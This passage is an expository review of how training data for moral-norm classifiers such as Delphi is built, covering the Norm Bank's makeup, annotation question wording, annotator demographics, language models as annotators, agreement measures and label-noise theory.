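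Jiang and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the training examples matters even more than their number. Training on 97,000 simple items gave about the same accuracy as the learning curve shows for 1,400 items from the whole Norm Bank.

Some of this advantage comes from the makeup of the test set. Only about 7% of the training items were simple, and the test set presumably had a similar mix, so the model trained on simple scenarios was tested mostly on a kind it had never seen. The result therefore partly reflects the general rule that training data should resemble test data. But real situations also come with context, and a dataset of bare actions contains no exceptions to learn from. With a fixed budget, it makes sense to collect several versions of "ignoring a phone call" that differ in who is calling and why before adding another bare action.

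### How many judgments 1.7 million items contain

The Norm Bank contains fewer human judgments than items because a program rewrote most of the judgments in several forms. Each Social Chemistry rule appears in its original form and in a negated one. Its action appears in four more items that share one label: the action alone, the action as a question, and both again with the background situation attached.

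The preprint gives the number of items from each source and the number of versions the program made. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rough count of the original judgments.

| Source | Items | Versions of each judgment | Estimated judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, open questions | 971,620 | 4 | 242,900 |
| Social Chemistry, yes/no | 477,514 | 2 | Mostly the same rules again |
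| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 6 | 24,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | 2 | 14,100 |
| ETHICS (part) | 20,948 | 2 | 10,500 |
| Comparisons of two actions | 28,296 | 1 | 28,300 |
| Total | 1,670,620 | | About 320,000 |

Some items compare two actions to decide which is more acceptable, and these come from a fifth dataset, Scruples. The other 1.64 million items come from about 292,000 judgments, so each judgment appears between five and six times on average.

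Even these 292,000 are not fully independent. Workers wrote the Social Chemistry rules in response to 104,000 situations, nearly three rules for each, and about 32,000 of the rules repeat the wording of another. Moral Stories pairs a moral action with an immoral one, so its 24,000 actions belong to about 12,000 stories, which workers wrote around norms from Social Chemistry. The distinct situations in the four main sources add up to about 141,000. Only 137 workers took part in Social Chemistry, an average of more than 2,100 rules per worker.

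Some of the judgments aren't about social or moral norms. Social Chemistry's workers could classify a rule as advice or as "it is what it is", and Forbes and colleagues kept those rules in the data. Delphi labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is a judgment about health.

The model still learns from the rewritten items that a question and a statement about the same action should get matching answers, and the versions with a background situation give it practice with longer inputs. But the rewritten items add no new norms or exceptions. If a norm applies to one situation in 5,000, the Norm Bank would contain about 28 situations that involve it, although counting every item would give more than 300.

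Counting distinct judgments instead of items also changes the learning curve. A random 0.1% sample would contain few rewritten versions of the same judgment, so its 1,400 items represent almost 1,400 judgments. The full training set contains about 240,000 judgments, so an increase of about 170-fold was enough to halve the error. Each new human judgment therefore reduces error more than the original curve suggests.

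### Can a sample of moral situations be representative?

The calculations above assume that scenarios are drawn at random from some population. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) question whether anyone can define that population. Delphi learns p(j | s), the probability of a judgment j given a description s. They argue that this requires the descriptions in its training data, the Norm Bank, to represent all the situations that require or allow a moral judgment. They find it unclear how anyone could determine what properties such a sample should have, let alone show that the Norm Bank has them.

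Talat and colleagues also note that every source dataset takes at least some of its situations from Reddit, and that short descriptions leave out most of the context. It may be impossible to know in advance which parts of the context a judgment depends on. They cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2016), in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

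The objection seems right for a general-purpose system. Anyone can add details to "ignoring a phone call" without end, such as who called, when, and after what quarrel. Unless someone decides which variations count as separate situations, nobody can say what share of all situations involve phone calls, so a figure like "one in 5,000" has no definite meaning.

A classifier doesn't strictly need a representative training set, though. Its average error in use is

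E = Σ q(s) × e(s)

where q(s) is how often scenario s comes up in use and e(s) is the classifier's error rate on it. The proportions in the training data don't appear in this formula. They matter indirectly, because e(s) tends to be high for kinds of scenarios with few training examples. Designers therefore need training examples of every kind of scenario that comes up in use, and a fair sample of those scenarios to test on.

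Designers can collect a representative sample of scenarios if they know where the classifier will be used. For a forum moderation tool, they can draw a random sample from the forum's comment log. Delphi had no such log before its release. Its public demo has since received more than four million queries, but people who are curious about a moral AI tend to ask it strange questions, so these queries don't represent everyday life.

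An experiment on hate speech shows how much a mismatch can hurt performance. Dynahate is a dataset of hateful and harmless posts that people wrote over four rounds of increasing difficulty. In the first round, they tried to write posts that would fool an existing classifier. Later they edited those posts, adapted real hateful content from the internet and wrote hard cases about particular groups. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi and the original T5-11B on at most a few hundred of these posts and measured F1.

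| Training posts | Model | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from round 1 | T5-11B | 86.7 | 56.1 |
| 100 from round 1 | Delphi | 86.3 | 67.6 |
| 100 from each round | T5-11B | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| 100 from each round | Delphi | 88.8 | 79.6 |

When T5-11B was trained only on posts from round 1, its score fell by 30 points on the later rounds, a drop that a test on round 1 would not have revealed. Delphi's earlier training, on more than a million examples from the Norm Bank and common-sense questions, recovered 11.5 of those points. Adding 300 posts from the later rounds to T5-11B's training data recovered 19.9.

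Deciding which norms apply is a broader task than detecting hate speech, and the numbers for it could be quite different. Still, the experiment suggests that the objection holds when the population of inputs is undefined. Delphi's accuracy on held-out Norm Bank items can't measure how well it judges moral situations in general, because nobody has defined that population. For a known stream of inputs, designers can detect and repair an unrepresentative training set, although they will still need targeted sampling for the rare norms in the stream.

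### Whether current models still need large labelled sets

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi's lead over general language models as evidence that AI systems need explicit moral training. Delphi scored 92.8% against GPT-4's 79.5%, but the comparison is old, and GPT-4 had no examples showing how the Norm Bank's annotators use their labels, such as where they draw the line between "bad" and "neutral". Three examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 15 points, and 30, the most its prompt could hold, raised it by almost 23.

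More recent work removes human labels altogether. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a language model labels a dataset by looking for the set of labels that fits together best. The score for a set of labels is roughly

Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled items) − penalty for contradictions

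where xᵢ is an item and yᵢ its proposed label. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The penalty applies to logical conflicts, such as rating A as better than B and B as better than A.

The search starts with a few random labels. At each step, the program tries a label for one item, fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels. Developers can then train the model on the resulting labels.

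Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four open models with between 7 and 70 billion weights, using 2,024 yes/no items from the Norm Bank. In a typical item, the model judges whether it is true that "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." With prompting alone, the untuned version of Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance, and Llama-3.1-70B reached about 75% accuracy. With ICM, all four models reached at least 81% and matched or beat versions trained on human labels.

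On ETHICS, the gains varied by topic. Accuracy on everyday moral judgments rose from 65% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral-7B. On the utilitarian questions, which ask which of two scenarios is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% and from 49% to 60%, respectively. Models trained on human labels did better than ICM alone, but a further round of training on the ICM labels closed the gap on most tasks.

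These results make it hard to justify paying for thousands of labels on common cases. They don't show that large labelled sets have no value, because Alizadeh and colleagues worked with only about 2,000 Norm Bank items. Delphi scored 98.0% on the same type of item after training on almost 400,000 of them. Some of Delphi's lead may come from familiarity with how the program-generated negations are worded, which has nothing to do with norms. The newer models may also have had an advantage, since both datasets had been public for years and some of the answers could have been in those models' training text.

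The yes/no items also test only part of the task, since the model has to decide whether a stated judgment is true but not which norms the situation involves. ICM depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Alizadeh and colleagues note that it seems to work only when the concept is already salient to the model. ICM is therefore likely to help least with rare norms, unusual exceptions and the rules of small communities.

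The four models are much weaker than the best current ones, which can probably apply more of these norms without any labels. But even GPT-5.2 scored below the baseline on Reddit communities' own rules about relevance. A few well-chosen cases can make a large difference with written rules like these, as five decided cases did for the model Jev on Facebook's hate speech policies.

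## Choosing annotators and the question they are asked

A few well-chosen cases help only if their labels record what the designers wanted to know, which depends partly on how the designers word the question. Suppose a block of flats bans large dogs. Designers can ask annotators whether the dog in a photo is large and apply the ban themselves, or show annotators the ban and ask whether the dog breaks it. People find fewer violations when they see the rule, although both methods should logically give the same result.

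### Asking about the facts or about the rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared the two procedures in four settings. They wrote a fictional rule for each, modelled on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. An item breaks its setting's rule if it has any of three features.

| Setting | Items | Features that break the rule |
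|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals | Photos of food | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pets | Photos of dogs | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments | Posts from online forums | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language |

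Each setting had 2,000 items. For every item, 20 annotators answered the factual questions and 20 different annotators judged it against the rule. The labels, including those from a later control condition, cost almost $24,000 before tax.

In an invented example, a photo shows a fairly large, slightly shaggy dog. In the factual condition, 20 people who have never seen the pet rule answer three yes/no questions about the dog. Nine say it is large, five say it is not well groomed, and one says it looks aggressive. Some people report two features, so 12 of the 20 report at least one. A program then counts each of these 12 people as having found a violation, although nobody asked them about one. The label is 12/20, or 0.60.

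In the rule condition, 20 other people read the pet rule, say whether the dog breaks it, and then tick the features that justify their answer. Eight say it does, so the label is 0.40. If the designers go by the majority, the dog is banned under the factual procedure but allowed under the rule procedure.

A gap of this size is realistic. In the meal and pet settings, the factual procedure produced violation rates 15 to 20 percentage points higher on average. In the clothing and comment settings, the gap was in the same direction but less than 8 points. People also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when they could see the rule.

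Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The share of items with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The share was 63% among contentious meals, where at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest.

The 37.8% probably understates how many meals the question affected, because with 20 labels on each side, even 12 against 8 is not a significant difference. When opinion is evenly split, a gap must be about 30 points to be significant. At a 5% significance threshold, up to 5% of items can also appear significant by chance, so the 3.5% for comments is not evidence that the question affected any particular comment, even though the average gap there was significant.

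The difference carried over to trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using people's rule judgments as the correct answers. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. The lost accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the data. For comments, moving from factual labels to rule labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, whereas moving to a larger language model raised it by 2.1%. (The comment results varied a lot between training runs, and not every test found a significant difference.)

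The comparison favours rule labels by design, because the test set is made of them too. It is a fair test for anyone who wants a classifier to judge violations as people do, but it doesn't show that people who have read the pet rule are better at telling which dogs are large.

### Why people find fewer violations

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation, though they did not test this directly. Wrongly reporting a violation may harm a dog's owner in a way that wrongly calling the dog large does not. Since the rules were fictional and no owner stood to lose a flat, annotators would have had to imagine the harm or bring the habit from ordinary life.

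They also tested several other explanations. One was that a rule supplies context, since "high skin exposure" may mean one thing for an office and another for a night out. To test this, they gave a third group the factual questions with a hint about the purpose, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The gap between factual and rule labels remained in all four settings. For meals and pets, the hint did not significantly change the factual answers. For comments, it raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

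Asking about compliance instead of "violation", a word that might also put people off, made no significant difference. The results also did not differ significantly when Balagopalan and colleagues asked for the features before the judgment rather than after it. In contrast, Simon and Mahan found in 1971 that jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant did it. Balagopalan and colleagues also controlled for demographic differences between the groups, and the gap remained. Disagreement about what counts as "large" can't explain the gap either, because it should affect both procedures equally.

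The study's main limitations are in how it sampled annotators and items. All annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and lived in the United States or Canada. Balagopalan and colleagues also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably more common than in real use. The gap may be smaller for ordinary photos or comments.

The experiment tested conformity, since each rule clearly applied to every item in its setting. It doesn't show whether annotators are equally lenient when asked whether a norm applies. For a classifier that detects violations, it makes sense to show annotators the rule, ask for their judgment, and then ask which features justify it.

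### A written guideline or the annotator's own view

Annotators who read a rule may still interpret it by their own standards. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that designers should decide in advance whether they want this. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a standard that the designers have written down. (Balagopalan and colleagues class both as factual labelling, because deciding whether a post is hateful is still different from deciding whether it breaks a platform's rule.)

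Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave all of them the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% |

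Annotators given the short definition were no more consistent than those asked for their own views, and the same posts tended to cause disagreement within both groups. Annotators who get only a definition apparently fall back on their own opinions, so adding one sentence on what counts as "rude" is unlikely to give them a shared standard.

The 93.7% shows that people can apply a detailed standard consistently, whether or not the standard is good. Writing the standard down lets outsiders read it and object, but it takes a lot of work. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. No guideline covers every case, so annotators have to fill the gaps with their own judgment.

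Asking annotators for their personal views keeps differences of opinion in the data, but representing those differences fairly takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. Röttger and colleagues mention a study with 641 annotators that covered only 15 posts. They warn most strongly against leaving it unclear whether annotators should give their own views or apply a single standard, because the resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor consistent with one standard.

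Delphi's training data combines judgments made from several standpoints. In Social Chemistry, Forbes and colleagues told workers to record how good or bad a rule of thumb makes an action sound, even if they disagreed with the rule. The workers also estimated how many people would agree with the rule and rated cultural pressure by their own feelings. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to write scenarios that reflect what a typical person from the United States would think. Jiang and colleagues used the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged. A "bad" label in the Norm Bank may therefore record how one worker read another worker's rule, or what a worker guessed Americans would think.

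### Who the annotators are

Among Social Chemistry's workers, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, 44% had a bachelor's degree, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, found no demographic details about the annotators of ETHICS and Scruples, two of the Norm Bank's other sources, except that they worked on Mechanical Turk. The details available for the remaining sources fit the usual profile of American Mechanical Turk workers, who are younger, better educated, poorer and more often white than the US population.

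To find out whose values Delphi had learned, Fraser and colleagues turned psychological questionnaires into statements it could label. The only labels were good, bad and neutral, so they estimated its level of agreement with many of the statements by writing ten versions of each. Delphi's labels gave more weight to individual rights and freedoms than to religion and community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. Young and liberal Americans tend to have similar priorities.

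The match is suggestive, but the annotators may not be the only cause. Delphi's underlying language model had already learned from a large amount of English text, which could have had the same effect. Training the same model on labels from two different groups of annotators would help isolate their influence.

Forbes and colleagues have more direct evidence, from 400 rules of thumb that 50 workers each labelled. Women, city dwellers, people with more education and people in Democratic-leaning states expected wider agreement with the rules. The effects were small, and the largest coefficient was 0.104. Only education made a significant difference to how good or bad workers judged an action to be. This is mildly reassuring about differences within the pool, but it doesn't show how people outside the United States would have answered, because hardly any took part.

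Sometimes annotators lack knowledge that others have. Ziems and colleagues describe a NormBank entry that calls it normal for Cambodians to honour their ancestors on Cambodian New Year. The annotator who wrote it seems to have known the tradition, but another who didn't know it marked the behaviour as unexpected. All of NormBank's annotators lived in the United States, so a majority of them could easily make this kind of mistake.

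Recent annotator pools can be just as narrow. For *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), a dataset on how warm or competent people appear in writing, 74% of annotators were white, 86% were born in the United States or Britain, and about half had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Users of a dataset often can't check this. The public version of Social Chemistry leaves out the annotators' demographics, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to request them from the dataset's creators.

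### How much of the situation they see

A photo can reverse people's judgment of a briefly described action. Reading a book is usually harmless, for example, but not if the photo shows the reader driving a car. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) built the NormLens dataset from such pairs of actions and photos. They had a language model propose actions that would be fine in one setting and wrong in another, then searched for a photo to match the second setting. People who judged the resulting pairs called more than 70% of the actions acceptable or physically impossible, although the model had deemed all of them wrong.

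Han and colleagues conclude that a benchmark like theirs needs human annotators. That was reasonable for the model they used, GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date. The photo search may also have caused some of the mismatches, because a photo can loosely match a description but lack the detail that made the action wrong.

Annotators who get only text have to imagine the missing details. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, a study of moral judgments by people and models, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) told annotators to assume ordinary circumstances and add no facts. Everyone who reads "speaking loudly in a library" should then picture an open library with no emergency. The labels become more consistent, but they cover only the default case, so designers who want exceptions in the data have to write them into the scenarios.

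### Whether experience helps

Experience changes what annotators notice. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) collects German passages in which a speaker uses a moral value to support a demand, such as calling for a refugee cap in the name of safety. Five people judged the same 150 passages using the same detailed instructions. Two student assistants with a few months on the project called 23–24% of the passages moralizing, while three experts with one to more than two years on it averaged 38%. The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did.

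Becker and colleagues explain that the project defines moralizing more broadly than everyday language does, and that people absorb the definition over time. The experts' skill is therefore in applying this definition, and their agreement may come from having discussed cases together. Their labels also differed substantially from those in the corpus, which labels 73 of the 150 passages (49%) as moralizing. At a rate of 38%, an expert would on average have missed at least 16 of them. With only five annotators, personal habits could also account for some of the gap.

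Larger datasets suggest that training annotators helps modestly. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) analysed annotations of five types of moral value, such as care or loyalty, in tweets, Reddit comments and news. It used a statistical model to estimate the true labels from all the annotators' answers, then calculated each annotator's errors. Averaged over the five values, trained annotators missed about 50% of the moral content in tweets and Reddit comments, while crowd workers missed 58% in news articles. The trained annotators' false alarm rate averaged 8% on tweets and 6% on Reddit comments, compared with 15% for the crowd workers. The two groups read different texts, which may explain some of the difference.

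Annotators who charge less can cost more per usable example. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a task in which people decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of 41 crowd workers but still pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75. The students were also more accurate than crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English (80.8% against 68.5%), but the student sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

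The experience that norm annotators need depends on the question they are asked. A long-serving moderator knows a forum's rules better than a philosopher does, and neither is an authority on what most people find rude.

### What quality checks catch

Most projects combine several checks, and each one lets some errors through.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum approval rate on earlier tasks | People with a record of careless work | Careful people who misunderstand this task |
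| Quiz on the instructions | Misread definitions | People who pass and then rush |
| Trial round with feedback | Mistakes in applying the instructions | Later carelessness |
| Test items with known answers | Inattention | Mistakes on hard cases |
| Flags for uniform answers | People who always click the same option | People who click at random |
| Written reasons | Answers that ignore part of the scenario | Plausible reasons that the worker did not think of |
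| A second worker who reviews the reasons | Reasons that don't support the judgment | Mistakes that both workers make |

Ziems and colleagues used most of these for NormBank. They accepted workers with at least 100 earlier tasks and a 98% approval rate. Workers then had to answer at least five of six quiz questions correctly on the first attempt and produce three good entries in a trial round. Researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 trial submissions. Later, a program flagged workers whose answers hardly varied, and the researchers audited three random samples of 250 annotations. Median pay was $30 an hour. Even so, other workers disputed about half of the entries they reviewed. Attention checks cannot resolve disputes like the one about Cambodian New Year.

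Test items are usually easy on purpose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotation with the help of language models, tested new annotators on four quotations about which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Someone who fails such an item is probably not paying attention. Harder items would be riskier for moral labels, because designers could end up removing people for holding a minority view.

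Written reasons give designers more information for checking annotators' judgments. In NormLens, five people judged each situation as wrong, acceptable or impossible and explained why. Another worker then read each judgment with its reason and marked "I agree" or "I do not agree". For example, the reviewer should have rejected a judgment that reading at the wheel is acceptable because reading is always great. Han and colleagues kept only the approved judgments. Judging from their averages, this removed about 9% of the judgments for the situations they used for evaluation.

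A reviewer who has to choose between "I agree" and "I do not agree" may reject a sensible reason just because their own moral view differs. Asking reviewers whether the reason fits the scenario would avoid some of these rejections. Reasons are also useful data for a norm classifier, because annotators often mention the norm they had in mind.

Reviewers also need to check the negative labels. Becker and colleagues had a second annotator review only the passages already marked as moralizing. When three experts later reread the rest of the test set, they found another 278 moralizing passages. Largely as a result, such passages make up 45% of the test set but only 18% of the training and development data, where the negative labels were not rechecked. The equivalent mistake for norms would be to review only the "applies" labels.

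### Crowd workers who answer with language models

Written reasons are also the easiest answers for annotators to have a chatbot write. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, an online research platform, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

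The 44% measures what researchers noticed. Their most common clues were writing that sounded like AI and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of the 44, and neither is proof of AI use. Researchers who worry about the problem may also have been more likely to answer the survey. But the figure also misses well-disguised AI answers. Researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience reported sightings at a higher rate (60%), which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases.

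Common precautions include warning workers, blocking copy and paste, and showing the text as an image. These make cheating more tedious, but a determined worker can get around all of them, and software can't reliably detect model-written text. Of the 44 researchers, 57% removed suspect answers from at least some of their data, while 14% kept some without any special treatment.

A model-written reason is likely to be fluent and relevant, so a second worker will probably approve it. Respondents to the survey also worried that such answers resemble one another and hide differences between people. That would be a serious problem for free-text rules like those in Social Chemistry, which are valuable largely because they vary. The survey did not cover tick-box labels, which have no writing style to examine. The Norm Bank's main sources are from 2020, before chatbots were in common use, so these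 problems mostly affect new datasets.

### Language models as annotators

Designers can also openly use models in place of people. Machidon and colleagues tested this on 500 items from ETHICS, with three human annotators per item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88–89% of items. The human annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time, and the three models agreed with one another 91% of the time. For clear-cut verdicts like these, a model can more or less replace a human annotator.

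When annotators judged an everyday action to be wrong, they gave one or more of ten principles as reasons, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' reasons by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one annotator chose harm and respect and the other chose only harm, the overlap would be 1/2. For justice, annotators chose a single reason, so the table shows how often two annotators chose the same one.

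| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Single reason, justice | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People agree much less about principles than about verdicts, so a model's reasons are only somewhat further from a person's than another person's would be. The last column also includes four weaker open models, which may have lowered its figures. The larger difference is that the frontier models choose more similar principles to one another than people do. If designers replaced three people with these three models, the verdicts would hardly change, but the dataset would contain a narrower range of reasons. This matters a great deal if the classifier should name the norm, though it matters little for a classifier like Delphi.

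Models also tend to label more content as moral than people do, and researchers disagree about whether this is a strength. Skorski and Landowska found that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. The models missed 19.4% of moral content on average, compared with 52.7% for people, but they raised more false alarms (16.1% of cases, compared with 10.1%). In one Reddit comment about whether the French president should remove Algeria's "dictator", no human annotator marked any moral value, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority.

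An independent expert reviewed a selection of such cases and agreed with the models in most of them. But Skorski and Landowska had selected posts where the models found much more moral content than people did, so the check could not detect what the models had missed. Skorski and Landowska also estimated the true labels from the annotations themselves, so the 52.7% is less reliable than it looks.

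Models marked 59% of the 150 German passages as moralizing, while the experts marked 38%. Becker and colleagues treat many of the additional cases as errors. The models often labeled passages as moralizing because of words like "duty" or "right" when the passages only reported something, although other cases were borderline or lacked context.

Both interpretations can be right, because the tasks differ. A comment about a dictator may well express a moral value without using it to support a demand. Deciding which norms apply is closer to the German task, because in both a moral word in the text is not enough. Models in the NormAd-ETI audit also often treated an unrelated rule as relevant to the story. Designers who use models for these labels should therefore have people check a sample of the "applies" answers in particular.

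## How label errors and disagreement limit the classifier

Suppose three annotators have to say whether the norm of keeping quiet applies to "taking a phone call in the library lobby". If one of them skims and misses the word "lobby", the wrong label is a random error, and the other two will probably outvote it. If the website cuts the text off after "library", all three give the same wrong label, which is a shared error. If they all read the full text but differ about how people should behave in a lobby, they disagree about values, and none of them has made a mistake.

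The labels alone don't show whether annotators made an error or disagreed about values. In a two-to-one vote, the dissenting annotator could have read carelessly or had a thoughtful objection, and three matching votes could all be wrong. Collecting more votes helps reduce the effect of random errors, but an error that annotators share has to be found by someone who doesn't share it. Where values differ, there may be no single correct label.

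### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between annotators can be high just because one label is common. In this invented example, two annotators judge whether a norm applies to each of 100 scenarios.

| | B: applies | B: does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| A: applies | 10 | 5 |
| A: does not apply | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 scenarios. But since most of their labels are "does not apply", they would often agree even if they answered without reading. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

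α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed rate of disagreement, here 10/100 = 0.10. D_e is the rate to expect by chance, which is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool of all 200 differ. The pool contains 30 "applies" and 170 "does not apply", so

D_e = 2 × 30 × 170 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.256

and α = 1 − 0.10/0.256 ≈ 0.61. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. If the annotators had agreed on 45 cases of each label and still disagreed on ten, alpha would be 0.80. For a rare norm, 90% agreement is therefore weak evidence that annotators can recognise it.

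Alpha also works when annotators label different items. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used it to measure agreement among 23 trained annotators who had marked moral values in tweets. Agreement was low to moderate, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

Alpha measures how much annotators agree, not whether their labels are correct. It goes up when both annotators make the same mistake, such as overlooking the word "lobby". A low alpha doesn't show whether the annotators were careless or had different values.

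### What random errors cost

Suppose chance flips a share η of the labels in a test set with two possible labels. A classifier with a true error rate R will disagree with a label in two situations: the label is correct and the classifier is wrong, or the label is flipped and the classifier is right. Adding their probabilities gives

measured error = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

If the classifier is 95% accurate and 10% of the labels are flipped, the measured error is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, so the classifier scores 86%. Even a perfect classifier would score 90%. Designers who know η, the fraction of labels flipped, can solve the formula for the true accuracy, but they rarely know η exactly.

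Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why learning is still possible. As long as η is below 50%, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower expected measured error, so random noise doesn't change which candidate is best. It does make the candidates harder to tell apart, because it shrinks every gap between them by the factor 1 − 2η. At 20% noise, a 5-point gap in accuracy becomes a 3-point gap. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples to detect. The standard bound on the number of examples, m, therefore contains the square of this factor:

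m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here H is the number of candidate rules, ε is the highest acceptable true error, and δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse rule. Suppose a norm applies whenever certain features are all present, and there are 20 features to choose from. Then there are 2²⁰ candidate rules, about a million. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound gives these numbers:

| Labels flipped | Examples needed, relative to no noise | Sufficient number of examples |
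|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 22,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 39,000 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 88,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 351,000 |

The relative numbers of examples are more informative than the totals, which are pessimistic because the bound has to hold for any distribution of scenarios. Diochnos mentions a tighter bound in which the number of examples grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The original bound also assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right and that training finds the rule with the fewest disagreements. Neither is guaranteed for a large language model, which also starts with much knowledge that the formula doesn't account for.

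For norms, the most doubtful assumption is that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Annotators presumably make more mistakes on unusual cases, such as a shout in a burning library, than on ordinary ones. If the chance of a wrong label varies between cases but stays below 50%, theorists call this Massart noise. It can make the worse of two imperfect classifiers score higher.

A test set might have 900 ordinary scenarios, all labelled correctly, and 100 exceptions, of which 40 have the wrong label. Classifier A gets every exception right but makes 30 mistakes on ordinary scenarios. It disagrees with 30 + 40 = 70 labels and scores 93%. Classifier B gets every exception wrong but makes no other mistakes. It disagrees only with the 60 correct labels on exceptions, so it scores 94%, even though it makes more than three times as many actual mistakes as A. Designers who want a classifier to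 learn exceptions should therefore concentrate on checking the labels for those exceptions.

Deliberate sabotage does more damage than random errors. Diochnos shows that if attackers can supply whole examples, both scenario and label, no learner can guarantee an error below ε in the worst case once they control a share ε/(1 + ε) of the data. For an error of 5%, that share is about 4.8%. The risk of sabotage is probably small with vetted workers, but larger for votes collected on a public website.

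### Votes and shared mistakes

A majority vote reduces random error quickly. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With five annotators, the figure is 94.2%.

These numbers change if every annotator gets some of the same scenarios wrong. Suppose each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but they all mislabel the same tenth of the scenarios. On the rest, each is right 88.9% of the time, independently of the others.

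| Annotators | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one scenario in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% |

Voting removes the independent errors in the last column but not the errors caused by misleading scenarios. Comparing individual accuracy would not reveal this problem, because a single annotator is right equally often in both columns. Shared errors can persist even with many annotators. In the experiment with factual questions and rules, the two questions produced different labels even with 20 annotators per item, so at least one question must have led many annotators to err in the same direction.

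When annotators share a mistake, a classifier trained on their labels learns it as if it were part of the norm. If the test labels come from the same annotators, repeating the mistake counts as correct, which can make a bad classifier look better than it is. Random errors in the test labels instead lower a good classifier's measured performance.

Language models used as annotators share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten models that judged other systems' output and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

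n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

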